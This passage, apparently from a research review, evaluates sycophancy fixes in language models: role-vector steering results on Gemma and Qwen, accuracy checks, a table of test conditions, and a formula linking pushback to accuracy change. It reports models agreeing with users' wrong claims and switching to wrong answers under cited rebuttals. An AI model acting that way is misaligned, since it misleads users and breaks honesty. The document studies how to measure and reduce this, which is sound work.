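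On average, the three role vectors reduced the lead of the user's answer 68% as much as targeted steering did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. They lowered the share of sycophantic answers by an average of 9.2 points in Gemma, compared with 8.9 for targeted steering, but by 13.0 points in Qwen, compared with 20.9. The Judge vector lowered it by only 4.4 points in Qwen. Random vectors also reduced the lead in Qwen, so part of the effect there may come from any disturbance of that size.

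The study checked accuracy only on Qwen, using eight true and eight false factual claims. An AI reviewer that knew which vector had produced each reply found the correct fact in all 16 replies for Skeptic and Judge. For Devil's Advocate, it found the correct fact in 13 and could not settle the other three. The unsteered model and targeted steering also scored 16, so the role vectors showed no advantage in accuracy. Eight true claims are also too few to detect moderate harm. A vector that caused wrong answers to 30% of true claims would still score eight out of eight about 6% of the time. The study did not test whether the steered models could still learn from evidence.

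*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* found that steering did reduce agreement with correct claims. Llama-3-8B represented sycophantic and factual agreement in largely separate parts of its vector space, but the steering direction overlapped equally with both. A model may therefore contain information that could distinguish the two, even if an averaged steering vector does not use it.

### What a fair test must include

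A fix should face at least five conditions, with the same questions before and after the change. The examples assume that helium is correct.

| Condition | Example | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong user | The model answers helium, and the user says hydrogen without giving a reason | The model keeps helium |
| Right user | The user says helium, either in the first prompt or after the model answers hydrogen | The model doesn't contradict a correct claim, and adopts correct claims more often than wrong ones |
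| Evidence | The model sees a passage that settles the question, or one that only appears to | The first passage changes a wrong answer, and the second doesn't change a right one |
| Pushback | "Are you sure?" follows both right and wrong answers | The model keeps right answers and corrects wrong ones after checking them |
| Credible source | A reference work or a source with a poor record endorses an answer | The reliable source has more influence |

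Tests of a fix for sycophancy should include users who are correct, because a model that contradicts everyone will score well if every user in the test is wrong. The model doesn't have to accept every correct claim, since some come without support. But if it accepts correct and incorrect claims equally often, it is not using its own knowledge to tell them apart.

The test should include misleading evidence because the appearance of support can be enough to sway a model. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found that rebuttals with citations led models to switch to wrong answers at the highest rate. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) likewise reports that a model willing to change its answer is not necessarily selective about when it does so. A test of credible sources should therefore include cases in which the source is wrong, and should judge the model's response by the reliability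 stated in the prompt.

Pushback requires two separate rates, because its effect on accuracy also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is the share of first answers that are correct, k the share of those that the model abandons, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

With full-length replies, Qwen3-4B had a = 0.66, k = 0.136 and c = 0.432 on MMLU, so pushback raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. On an easier set of questions, with a = 0.86 and the same k and c, pushback would lower accuracy by about 5.6 points. The model would handle challenges equally well on both sets, but the net change in accuracy would make its response look helpful on MMLU and harmful on the easier set.
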